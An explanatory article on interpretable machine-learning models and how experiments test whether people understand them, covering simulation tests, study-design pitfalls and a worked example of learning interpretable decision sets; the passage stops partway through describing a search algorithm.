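# Interpretable machine-learning models and tests of whether people understand them

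## What it means to understand a model

Interpretable machine learning is a branch of computer science that deals with models people can read. A machine-learning model is a procedure that a computer works out from past examples and then applies to new cases. Lenders use such models to score applicants for credit, and researchers have built them to estimate which pneumonia patients are likely to die. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that users cannot see their workings or cannot follow them. Researchers have responded by building models short and plain enough to read, and by producing explanations of models that nobody can read. Both approaches assume that someone who has read the model or the explanation will know what the model will do. That assumption can be wrong, and experiments can test it. Himabindu Lakkaraju, a computer scientist at Harvard University, has worked for about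 a decade on both the models and the experiments.

### Features, labels and accuracy

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) uses a public dataset of 15,682 people. Each record lists facts about one person, called *features*, such as age and education. It also includes a *label*, the answer that a model should learn to give, which here is whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. A *classifier* is a model that sorts cases into categories, in this case two. During training, a program adjusts the numbers inside the classifier so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible.

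A classifier could correctly label the examples it was trained on just by storing them, so researchers hold some examples back for testing. Hase and Bansal split 10,662 movie-review excerpts, labelled positive or negative, into 70% training data, 10% for checks along the way and 20% test data, which play no part in the fitting. A classifier's accuracy is the share of test cases it gets right.

Accuracy is an average over many cases, but a user usually has only one case to consider. If two classifiers each get 90% of the test cases right but make their mistakes on different cases, they give opposite answers on one case in five. A user who knows only the 90% figure cannot tell which classifier is running. Their best guess is that the model will be right, but they can use this to predict its answer only if they already know the right answer, and the prediction fails whenever the model is wrong.

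Researchers also normally split one set of examples at random into training and test data, so both share any peculiarities of that set. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often, because they received more aggressive treatment. Test data from the same source would contain the same pattern, so the model would score well for using it. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would withdraw the care that had kept these patients alive. Someone who could read the model and see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have a chance to prevent this.

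### Reading the model, or reading an account of it

For a sense of what a readable model looks like, take one that Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave to people in an experiment. It is a logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features. There are five features, a to e. The reader multiplies a by 0.2, b by −0.09, c by −0.26, d by 0 and e by −0.21, sums the products and adds 0.02. Call the total T. A last step turns T into a number between 0 and 1:

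output = 1 / (1 + 2.7^(−T))

The answer is "yes" if the output is at least 0.5. For an invented case with a = 10, b = 20, c = −5, d = 3 and e = 4, T is 0.68 and the output is about 0.66, so the answer is yes. If e rises to 8, T drops to −0.16 and the output to about 0.46, so the answer becomes no. A careful reader can also see that feature d has no effect, and that the last formula isn't needed to find the answer, because the output passes 0.5 exactly where T passes zero.

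An *interpretable model* is one whose own form a person can read and follow. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) require the logic of such models to be explicit by design and small enough for a person to follow. They prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that no interpretable version of a large language model is known and that explanations made after training are often the only ones available.

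Such an account is a *post hoc explanation*, which is separate from the model. For example, to explain a black box's output for one movie review, a widely used method called LIME generates many altered versions of the review, records the black box's output on each, and fits a small linear model to those outputs. In Hase and Bansal's set-up, the reader then saw five features with their estimated weights. These weights come from the linear model, so the reader still cannot see inside the black box. An explanation's *fidelity* is how often it gives the same output as the model it describes, and for a post hoc explanation this can be below 100%. The logistic regression needs no such check because the reader sees the model itself.

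LIME's explanation is also *local*, meaning it concerns a single prediction. For a lending model, a local explanation might be "this application failed mainly because of the applicant's debts". A *global* explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, such as "the model relies mostly on debts and late payments, and hardly at all on age". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that a local explanation suits someone who needs a justification for one decision, whereas scientific understanding or a search for bias calls for a global one.

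Each local explanation covers only a small part of a model's behavior. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes local approximations as accurate only for a "slice" of the model, and a reader may not notice where that accuracy ends. Lipton gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image on which a neural network's output most depends. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied this problem with non-technical users, who have to build a picture of the whole model from explanations of individual predictions. They treated it as a case of the "illusion of explanatory depth", the common belief that one understands a mechanism better than one does. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, adds a philosophical reason to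 separate the two cases, which is that knowing why a model made one prediction need not be the same type of understanding as understanding the model.

### Transparency and post hoc interpretability

Lipton's essay divides what people had been calling "interpretability" into *transparency*, which concerns how a model works, and *post hoc interpretability*, which concerns what else one can learn from a model without seeing how it works.

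He further divides transparency into three kinds, according to what a person can understand. A model has *simulatability* if a person, given the input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation behind the output in a reasonable time. It has *decomposability* if each part makes sense by itself, as when a branch of a decision tree reads "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". *Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will arrive at a unique solution, but they cannot prove this for deep neural networks.

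A model can have one of these properties and lack the rest. A linear model with thousands of features is algorithmically transparent, but no one can work through it by hand. Even when a model is decomposable, its weights can mislead a reader who takes them at face value. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules.

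The simulatability of a single model varies with the input. Slack and colleagues show a decision tree that gives its answer five levels down for one input and ten levels down for another. They count 17 elementary operations for the first input and 32 for the second.

Lipton's category of post hoc interpretability includes written explanations, visualisations, local explanations such as LIME's, and explanation by example ("this tumour looks malignant because it resembles these others"). He points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense, since people can justify their decisions without anyone knowing how their brains reached them. Post hoc explanations don't reduce predictive performance, because they leave the black box unchanged, but they can be false. Lipton compares them to the reasons given in college admissions, where appeals to "leadership" or "originality" have often disguised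 racial or gender discrimination. He warns that developers who tune explanations to please people may produce plausible but misleading ones, deliberately or not.

### Interpretable by declaration

Lipton complained that many papers "proclaim interpretability axiomatically". A year later, Doshi-Velez and Kim described the same habit, in which a researcher asserts that some class of models, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, is interpretable and then presents an algorithm that finds good models within the class. They called the underlying standard "you'll know it when you see it".

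Equating interpretability with a simple form, such as few rules or a shallow tree, had some justification. Short rule lists do look readable to people, who are the right judges of readability. The definition was also very convenient, because it turned interpretability into an optimisation problem, which machine-learning researchers are good at solving, and they didn't have to recruit participants or get ethics approval. But researchers can't tell from form alone whether all rule lists are equally readable, or whether a model with few features is easier or harder to follow than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

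Surveys of the literature suggest that researchers rarely test explainability with people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in their titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, contained one. One reason given for not testing was that the model was explainable by design. The 0.7% is surely too low, because the search would miss user studies not mentioned in the abstract, but Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold undercount would bring it only to 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose count differs in what it includes, found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to classify the papers,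 and its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, adopts Lipton's notion of simulatability and limits the depth of decision trees so that they meet it.

### Three levels of evaluation, and a test with a right answer

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed to put such claims on a scale according to the evidence behind them.

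- *Application-grounded* evaluation uses real users on the real task. If a system is for doctors who diagnose a particular disease, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the researcher counts errors.
- *Human-grounded* evaluation uses people on a simplified task. Lay participants can stand in for experts, which makes the study larger and cheaper.
- *Functionally-grounded* evaluation uses no people. A formal quantity, such as the depth of a tree, serves as a proxy for how well people would do.

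Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted proxies for interpretability on the condition that someone should already have shown, with human participants, that the class of models is interpretable or that the quantity measures interpretability. On this view, earlier claims that a model was interpretable because of its form were functionally-grounded evaluations that lacked the required human studies.

For the simplified tasks, they suggested asking people to choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output for a given input (forward simulation), or predict how a change to the input would alter the output (counterfactual simulation). Researchers later used simulation largely because it has a right answer, which they can find by running the model. That answer does not depend on whether the model is correct about the world. The same test works for an interpretable model and for an explanation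 of a black box, so researchers can compare the two.

The meaning of simulatability has changed somewhat. Lipton treated it as a property one could more or less judge from a model's size. Slack and colleagues measured it by having 1,000 people run decision trees, logistic regressions and small neural networks by hand, and found that accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable "when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs", which need not involve stepping through its calculations.

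Neither version is quite the same as understanding. A participant with a calculator can fill in Slack's worksheet line by line without learning what the model does in general. Slack and colleagues therefore treat their tasks as a minimum. If people fail them, the model should not count as interpretable, but passing is weaker evidence that it is. The minimum still has practical uses. In their example, a defence attorney whose client has received a risk score from a model needs to check that the score is correct and to argue about how far a small change in the facts would have moved it.

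### Understanding, trust, preference and good decisions

Many studies that do involve people measure something else. Four things are easy to run together:

- understanding a model, in the sense of being able to say what it will do;
- trusting it, or being willing to rely on it;
- liking its explanation, or finding it clear and satisfying;
- deciding well with its help.

Much of the confusion comes from questionnaires. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust by surveys and questionnaires. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists items that studies have used to measure understanding, including "Was the AI system confusing or not confusing". A person can answer that sincerely and be wrong about the model. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that amounted to asking people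 whether they thought the system was explainable, yes or no. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) lists what user studies typically measure as task performance, knowing when to trust the model, and self-reported understanding and trust, but does not include tested understanding.

In a typical recent experiment, reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts that explain a model's predictions, with and without accompanying text written by a language model. The text raised participants' ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their ratings of trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in rated understanding. Truss and colleagues call this understanding "perceived" throughout, and they acknowledge that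 their design does not objectively measure what participants understood. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the text made participants any better at predicting the model's outputs.

People's sense of understanding sometimes matches their actual understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations that participants found easy were also the ones whose stated content they had taken in. But Hase and Bansal found no sign that users' ratings of an explanation predicted how much it helped them in counterfactual simulation. Rong, Leemann and colleagues surveyed 97 user studies in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) and report that explanations raise people's sense of understanding but have mixed effects on tested understanding.

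People can trust a model because they misunderstand it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in a study that misleading explanations can lead domain experts to trust an untrustworthy black box.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) separates the four most clearly. Participants looked at photographs of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time, and its answers were explained with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. One group had to predict the AI's answer, while another had to make the judgement themselves, with the AI's answer as advice.

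| | Predicting the AI (183 people) | Deciding with its advice (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64% with either explanation | No significant difference overall; when the AI was wrong, 63% with similar meals and 48% with ingredients |
| More trusted | Similar meals (58% of people) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |

A researcher who tested only prediction would have judged the explanations equal. One who asked the decision-makers which explanation they liked or trusted would have chosen the ingredient list, even though people who saw it more often followed the AI when it was wrong. The AI was a mock-up and nothing was at stake, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

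They suspect effort is the cause. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can skim it and take the AI's advice when they only have to judge a meal. A small follow-up study fits this. Eleven people did the same decision task while thinking aloud, which more or less forces people to pay attention, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people in the prediction task had.

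Buçinca and colleagues therefore regard predicting a model's output as a "proxy task", a stand-in for the decisions that matter. Moshkovitz and colleagues want experiments to measure performance on a concrete task rather than whether users find an explanation plausible or satisfying, though they allow that knowing what a model does may itself be the goal. That is plainly the defence attorney's goal, but a doctor treating a patient needs the decision to be right, and a good score at predicting the model is at best indirect evidence that it will be.

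## How a test of understanding works

In a test of understanding, a researcher picks a model and some cases, lets people learn about the model, and asks them to predict its outputs on further cases. The researcher then checks the predictions against the model's outputs and compares people's scores with those of others who were given less information. A careless choice at any of these steps can let people score well without understanding the model.

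### One experiment from start to finish

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how accurate an explanation has to be before people can use it. Each case was a randomly generated wiggly line of 200 points, with a peak or valley 30 points wide added somewhere along it. An "AI" put lines with an added peak in Class A and lines with an added valley in Class B. There was no real model, because the researchers set each answer when they generated the line. They therefore knew exactly what each answer depended on, which researchers rarely know about a trained black box.

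The explanation was coloured shading meant to mark the part of the line that determined the answer. In the accurate version, the shading covered the added peak or valley. In the other versions, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways to reduce the overlap to 85%, 70% or 55%. They recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to one version.

In the learning phase, participants guessed how the AI would answer each of 20 shaded lines, seeing the AI's answer after each guess. The test phase had 20 more shaded lines and no feedback. A participant's score was the share of test lines on which their guess matched the AI's answer. Half of the lines belonged to each class, so a person guessing at random would score about 50%.

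People with accurate shading averaged 69%, compared with 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% for the other versions. Of the 51 people with accurate shading, 23 scored at least 80%, while many of the rest stayed near 50%. Baer and colleagues don't know why so many people failed with a fully accurate explanation.

Because every group saw some shading, the experiment can't show how much an explanation helps compared with none. It also can't show whether badly placed shading was merely useless or drew attention away from the right place.

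### Five kinds of question

Baer and colleagues used forward simulation, but researchers can ask participants other kinds of questions. Suppose a lending model refuses anyone whose debts exceed half their yearly income and accepts everyone else.

- *Forward simulation*: an applicant's debts are 60% of her income. What will the model answer?
- *Counterfactual simulation*: the model refused this applicant. Would it still refuse her if her debts fell to 40% of her income?
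- *Verification*: someone claims that the model accepted an applicant with debts at 70% of income. Does that fit the rule?
- *Description*: which applicants does the model refuse? Answer in your own words.
- *Error spotting*: the model refused this applicant. Was that a mistake?

Researchers can check answers to simulation and verification questions by running the model, but people have to mark descriptions. Two people marked the 200 descriptions that Baer and colleagues collected, and at first they agreed on 173. Multiple-choice questions are easier to mark, but people can guess the answer or recognise one they could not have produced. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They tested whether 70 human-resources employees and job seekers understood a dashboard that shows how fairly a job-matching algorithm treats different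 groups, and they gave almost half of the marks for written explanations.

To score a test of error spotting, the researcher has to know whether the applicant would have repaid the loan, which can't be found by running the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 32 papers with human experiments and sorted their measures of understanding by what a person has to know: the right answers, the model's answers, or where the two differ. In a yes/no task, anyone who sees the model's answer and knows whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. So a person who knows a lot about lending can be good at spotting errors while knowing little about the model.

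The questions also differ in difficulty. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people written rules about which meals an alien likes and asked forward, verification and counterfactual questions. They recorded accuracy, response time and a rating of how hard the rules were to use. Across three experiments, people took about 14 to 20 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than forward ones, and got more of them wrong. The counterfactual question came last in each set of three, so practice should, if anything, have made it easier.

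Someone can pass one kind of test and fail another. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with accurate shading, only 12 could say that the AI used peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. These 11 people may have learned to use the shading without grasping the rule, or they may have grasped it but been unable to put it into words, and one written question isn't enough to determine which.

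Forward simulation may also miss partial knowledge. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) argue that a person may have learned a few of the cues a model uses without knowing how it combines them. They had people edit hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident in its verdict of "fake" or "genuine". For one classifier, a logistic regression over words, people who had seen the word weights during training predicted its test outputs about as well as people who hadn't (54.5% against 53.1%), but their edits lowered its confidence more (by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9).

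### Simulation gain

A score of 70% on yes/no cases could be impressive, or it could be what anyone would get after seeing a few of the model's outputs. Researchers who want to know what an explanation contributes therefore measure *simulation gain*:

simulation gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict 62% of a model's outputs after seeing examples, and 70% after seeing the same examples with explanations, the gain is 8 percentage points. The two conditions must differ only in the explanation. If only the people given explanations see examples of the model's outputs, the examples might account for the whole gain.

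*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same subtraction to a trained model that replaces the human participant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) explains that other researchers use language models in that role because studies with people are hard to scale up.

### When knowing the answer passes for knowing the model

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes/no cases, and a participant knows all the right answers but nothing about the model. If she predicts that the model will always be right, she scores 80%. The 20 cases she gets wrong are the model's errors, which are probably the ones a user most needs to foresee.

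Now suppose the researcher builds the test from 50 cases the model gets right and 50 it gets wrong. The same participant with the same strategy scores 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

What she knows about the right answers is her *task prior*. To see why a half-and-half test cancels it, let *a* be the share of test cases that the model gets right, and *h* the chance that the participant knows the right answer to a case. Assume that *h* is the same whether the model is right or wrong. If she always predicts that the model will agree with her, her prediction is correct when both are right and when both are wrong:

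score = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

When *a* is 0.5, this comes to 0.5 for every value of *h*.

| What the participant knows | Model right on 80 of 100 cases | Model right on 50 of 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every right answer, nothing about the model | 80% | 50% |
| The right answer 60% of the time, nothing about the model | 56% | 50% |
| Nothing about either | 50% | 50% |
| Everything the model will answer | 100% | 100% |

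Adding even more of the model's errors would make the test worse. If the model were wrong on every item, a participant who noticed this could score 100% by always giving the wrong answer.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove the problem either. Participants might start out unsure whether the model is any good, and predict 65% of its outputs on the 80-of-100 set. After reading sensible-looking explanations, they might decide that the model is competent and predict that it will give the right answer every time. Their score would rise to 80%, a gain of 15 points, though they had learned nothing about when the model fails. On the half-and-half set, this strategy can't take them above 50%.

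Hase and Bansal balanced their cases in this way. They also used equal numbers of wrong "yes" and wrong "no" outputs, so that participants could not benefit from always giving the same answer. For counterfactual questions, they chose changes that were equally likely to change the output or leave it the same.

A test split evenly between cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong does not reflect ordinary use. Someone who assumes that an 80% accurate model is always right will predict it correctly four times out of five in ordinary use, which may be good enough for some purposes, but only half the time on this test. A very accurate model may also make too few errors to fill half the test. Researchers can address the first problem by reporting separate scores for the two kinds of case, so that readers can weight them as they like.

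Another option is a task that participants know nothing about, which is why Lage and colleagues invented an alien and Baer and colleagues used random lines. Arora and colleagues chose fake hotel reviews because people identify them only about 60% of the time. One of their classifiers, built on a neural network called BERT, was right on 89.8% of reviews. The formula above implies that someone with 60% accuracy and no knowledge of this classifier would correctly predict its answers about 58% of the time. Participants who saw no explanations did so 57% of the time.

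But an unfamiliar task also removes the prior knowledge that people need to catch errors. An explanation of a model comes from the model, so it has no independent information about the right answer. A doctor who reads that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk of dying can object only because she already knows something about asthma. Chen and colleagues show formally that, unless one assumes some human knowledge of the task, explanations may help people predict a model but can't help them recognise its errors. They acknowledge that their experiments don't test this result directly, though participants did agree with the model more often when the researchers removed the cues participants would normally rely on. A test about aliens therefore measures forward simulation cleanly, but it doesn't measure whether a hospital's doctors will notice a bad recommendation.

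### Other design faults

Some explanations contain the model's output. Hase and Bansal showed participants LIME explanations that included the predicted output, so anyone looking at one could copy the answer. This isn't a fault with an interpretable model, because the researcher wants to measure whether people can work out the output from the rules. With a local explanation, the researcher has to ask about a different case from the one explained, or hide the explanation during the test. Participants then have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants found hard. Arora and colleagues therefore put one test case after every two training cases rather than testing only at the end. Baer and colleagues could leave the explanation on the screen because their shading marked a place on the line without showing whether it was a peak or a valley.

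When the same people take a test before and after they see explanations, improvement from practice can be mistaken for understanding. This design removes the large differences between people by comparing each person with themselves, but by the second round they have also spent longer with the model. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in their forward test to the explanations alone, yet their participants had also gone back to the learning examples a second time, which could have helped by itself. Verheyden and colleagues gave the same questions before and after about 17 minutes with their dashboard, and the median score rose from 39.6% to 43.2%. No one answered the questions twice without using the dashboard in between, so repetition could account for a rise that small. A group that goes through both rounds without the explanation would show how much scores improve from practice alone.

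Small samples are common. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* gives an average of 34.5 users per study, and Suh and colleagues found 13 papers with human tests that didn't report how many people took part. If a researcher splits 34 people into two groups of 17, and their scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, as Baer and colleagues assumed when planning their experiment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 12 points either way. A study of that size could easily miss a true gain of 8 points.

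Baer and colleagues planned their experiment, with 200 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points between two groups. The difference between fully accurate and 85% accurate shading was 6.6 points, with an interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The experiment was therefore too small to settle whether a slightly inaccurate explanation does any harm.

The results also depend on who remains in the sample. Lage and colleagues recruited 450 people and kept 191, mainly by dropping those who got too many practice questions wrong, so their results describe people who could already do the task. The exclusions removed people who were rushing through for the payment, but may also have raised the scores, as the researchers point out.

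Some researchers skip the test and ask participants whether they understood. In the groups with 70% and 55% accurate shading, nobody scored above 75%, and the averages were close to chance. Yet 40% and 37% of these groups agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with accurate shading. Ratings were related to scores only in the accurate group, with correlations no higher than 0.43. Verheyden and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between how well people thought they understood the dashboard and how well they did on the test. People's sense of understanding was more closely related to their prior familiarity with fairness metrics, with a correlation of 0.51.

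*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes tests of a user's knowledge as less subjective than ratings and easier to compare across studies. Test scores are still not very easy to compare, however. Verheyden and colleagues found no validated test of how well people understand fairness metrics, so they wrote their own, and they warn against comparing its scores with those from other questionnaires.

### Whether the score carries over to decisions

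Even a well-designed prediction test doesn't measure how well people make decisions with an AI's help. In the meal-photograph experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people predicted the AI's answers equally well whether its explanations showed similar meals or listed ingredients, but how well they caught its errors depended on which kind of explanation they saw.

The people who predicted the AI's answers saw 24 photographs, 12 with each type of explanation, and the researchers told them the true fat content. Anyone who always predicted the right answer would have scored 75%, the AI's own accuracy, but the participants averaged 64%. They scored only about 40% on the cases with faulty explanations, which implies roughly 72% on the others. If the two kinds of case had been equally common, the average would have been about 56%, not far above chance.

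The decision experiment had 102 people in three groups. The 18 who worked without the AI got 46% of the answers right, about what they would have got by guessing. The 19 who saw the AI's answers without explanations got 68%, and the 65 who saw both the answers and the explanations got 74%. Explanations therefore seem to have helped, but someone who copied the AI every time would have scored 75%.

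The two explanations were about equally useful when the AI was right (78% correct with similar meals and 81% with ingredients), and the gap appeared only when it was wrong. Each person saw only three errors with each explanation, so the gap is based on fewer than 200 answers per explanation, though the repeat experiment found the same result. The prediction experiment showed no sign of a difference on the cases the AI got wrong (40% with similar meals and 41% with ingredients).

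The comparison between the two experiments is imperfect because the groups differed in what they knew as well as in what they had to do. The people predicting the AI knew the true fat content, unlike the people making decisions.

Baer and colleagues accept that prediction is only a proxy, but they defend it as a minimum requirement. They argue that if an explanation can't help people predict what an AI will do under controlled conditions, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. That seems reasonable for decisions that depend on understanding, but some tasks don't require it. With Verheyden and colleagues' dashboard, 42 of 70 people correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst, and participants' scores on the understanding test did not predict who succeeded. The best predictor was how long they spent on the task. The dashboard displayed the worst-scoring groups directly,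 so people could find them without knowing what the fairness metrics meant. Verheyden and colleagues suspect that understanding would matter more for harder tasks, such as weighing one metric against another.

The participants and tasks in these experiments also often differ greatly from those in real use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice. Twenty used lay people or online crowd workers, 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) cites an experiment in which people with no role in college admissions decided whom to admit, and argues that participants put less effort into tasks in which they have no stake. According to the survey, the most consistent findings typically come from studies whose tasks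 closely match the participants' real work.

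## Decision sets: rules that can be read one at a time

How easily people can read a model made of if-then rules depends largely on how the rules fit together. In a *decision list*, the rules are joined by "else", so each one applies only if none of the earlier ones did. The rules in a *decision set* have no order, so a reader can in principle take each one alone. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) argued in *Interpretable Decision Sets* that this makes sets easier to understand than lists. They developed a way to learn decision sets from data and then tested how well students understood a set and a list.

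### What "else" does to a rule

From the records of patients with various diseases, Lakkaraju and colleagues learned a decision list that begins like this (the BMI figures are evidently rescaled from the usual units):

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, answer "lung cancer".
2. Else, if the patient is at risk of depression, answer "depression".
3. Else, if the patient has a BMI of at least 0.2 and is at least 60, answer "diabetes".

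Four more lines follow, the last of which is "else diabetes".

The third rule mentions only older age and a high BMI, but it applies only to people who are also not at risk of depression and fail at least one of the three conditions for lung cancer. A 65-year-old with a BMI of 0.3 who is at risk of depression gets the answer "depression", because the second rule applies first. To interpret the sixth rule, the reader has to exclude five earlier ones. Rare classes also tend to appear low in a list, where the rules are hardest to interpret, even though a rare disease may be the one a doctor most needs to recognise.

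The decision set for the same records has seven rules, including these:

- If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, answer "lung cancer".
- If the patient is at risk of depression and has had it before, answer "depression".
- If the patient smokes, has a BMI of at least 0.2 and is at least 60, answer "diabetes".

Each of these rules applies whether or not the others do. But a 65-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a BMI of 0.3 satisfies both the lung-cancer rule and the diabetes rule, and some patients satisfy no rule at all. The model therefore needs a tie-break and a default answer. Lakkaraju and colleagues leave both choices to the user. In their experiments, they used the most common class in the training data as the default and broke ties in favor of the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines a rule's *precision* (how often it is right when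 it applies) with its *recall* (how much of its class it covers).

### From records to candidate rules

The method first uses a standard algorithm called Apriori to list every combination of conditions found in at least a chosen share of the records, here 1%. Apriori starts with single conditions and builds up to longer combinations, because a combination can't be more common than any of its parts. The method then pairs each combination with every possible answer. With six diseases, "smoker and at least 60" gives six candidate rules, and most of them are bad.

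The remaining task is to choose a good subset of the candidates. Lakkaraju and colleagues define four quantities for this:

- *size* is the number of rules in the set;
- *length* is the number of conditions in a rule;
- *cover* is the group of patients who satisfy a rule's conditions, whatever illness they have;
- *overlap* is the group of patients who satisfy the conditions of two rules at once.

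Ten invented patients are enough to see how these work.

| Patients | High BMI | At least 60 | Past depression | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | yes | yes | no | diabetes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | depression |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | diabetes |
| 6, 7 | no | no | yes | depression |
| 8 | no | no | yes | diabetes |
| 9 | no | yes | no | diabetes |
| 10 | yes | no | no | depression |

Suppose the mining step uses only the "yes" entries and keeps any combination that at least two patients share. It finds four: high BMI, age at least 60, both of these together, and past depression. A decision set built from these could have two rules. The diabetes rule is "if high BMI and age at least 60, then diabetes", and the depression rule is "if past depression, then depression".

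The diabetes rule covers patients 1 to 5 and is wrong about patient 4. The depression rule covers patients 5 to 8 and is wrong about patients 5 and 8. The two rules overlap on patient 5.

### The seven terms

The method scores a decision set on seven terms. In the formulas below, N is the number of patients (10), S is the number of combinations found by mining (4), and L is the length of the longest possible rule (2).

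| Term | What it rewards | Formula | Score for the two rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | Few rules | S − size | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| f2 | Short rules | L × S − total length of the rules | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| f3 | Little overlap between rules with the same answer | N × S² − patients in such overlaps | 160 − 0 = 160 |
| f4 | Little overlap between rules with different answers | N × S² − patients in such overlaps | 160 − 1 = 159 |
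| f5 | A rule for every class | Number of classes with at least one rule | 2 |
| f6 | Precision | N × S − wrong matches, added up over the rules | 40 − 3 = 37 |
| f7 | Recall | Patients whom at least one rule covers correctly | 6 |

The final score is the weighted sum λ1 × f1 + λ2 × f2 + … + λ7 × f7, where the user can set each weight λ to zero or any positive number. With every weight at 1, the two rules score 371. The large constants keep the terms from going negative, as the search method requires. They are the same for every set, so they don't affect the differences between scores or which set is best.

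Dropping the depression rule raises the score to 373. The set loses one point on f5 and two on f7, but gains five from having fewer rules, fewer conditions, no overlap and fewer wrong matches. If the user cares more about recall and sets λ7 to 3, the set with both rules scores 383 and the diabetes rule alone scores 381. The best decision set for a dataset therefore depends on the weights.

The two-rule model needs a tie-breaker or a default to classify three of the ten patients. Patient 5 satisfies both rules, so the model applies the diabetes rule, which has the higher F1 score (0.73 against 0.5). Patients 9 and 10 satisfy neither rule, so they get the default, diabetes. The model classifies seven of the ten patients correctly.

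Good weights are hard to guess. Filip and Kliegr (2019), who reimplemented the method as *PyIDS*, attribute the difficulty to the terms' different scales. For the ten patients, f5 can never exceed 2, while f3 can reach 160. Instead of guessing, Lakkaraju and colleagues had a program adjust the weights one at a time, looking for the most accurate model on 5% of the data. They rejected any model with more than 15 rules, more than 15% of cases uncovered, too much overlap, or a class without a rule.

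### Searching for a good set

With only 100 candidate rules there are 2^100 possible subsets, far too many to try. The score does have a helpful property called *submodularity*, which means that a rule adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. If A is a set of rules, B is a larger set containing all of A, and x is a rule in neither, then:

f(A with x) − f(A) ≥ f(B with x) − f(B)

The candidate rule "if at least 60, then diabetes" is right about patients 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9. Adding it to an empty set raises f7 by 5. If the set already contains the diabetes rule, adding the candidate raises f7 by only 1, for patient 9, and lowers f3 by 5 because both rules cover patients 1 to 5.

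For some submodular scores, a program can simply keep adding the rule that helps most. That approach has a good guarantee when adding a rule never lowers the score, but here it can, as the depression rule did. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore used *smooth local search*, an algorithm by the computer scientists Feige, Mirrokni and Vondrák. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with an empty list of favoured rules.
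2. Draw many random sets, in which each favoured rule appears with probability 2/3 and every other candidate with probability 1/3.
3. For each candidate, estimate how much higher the score is, on average, with the rule than without it.
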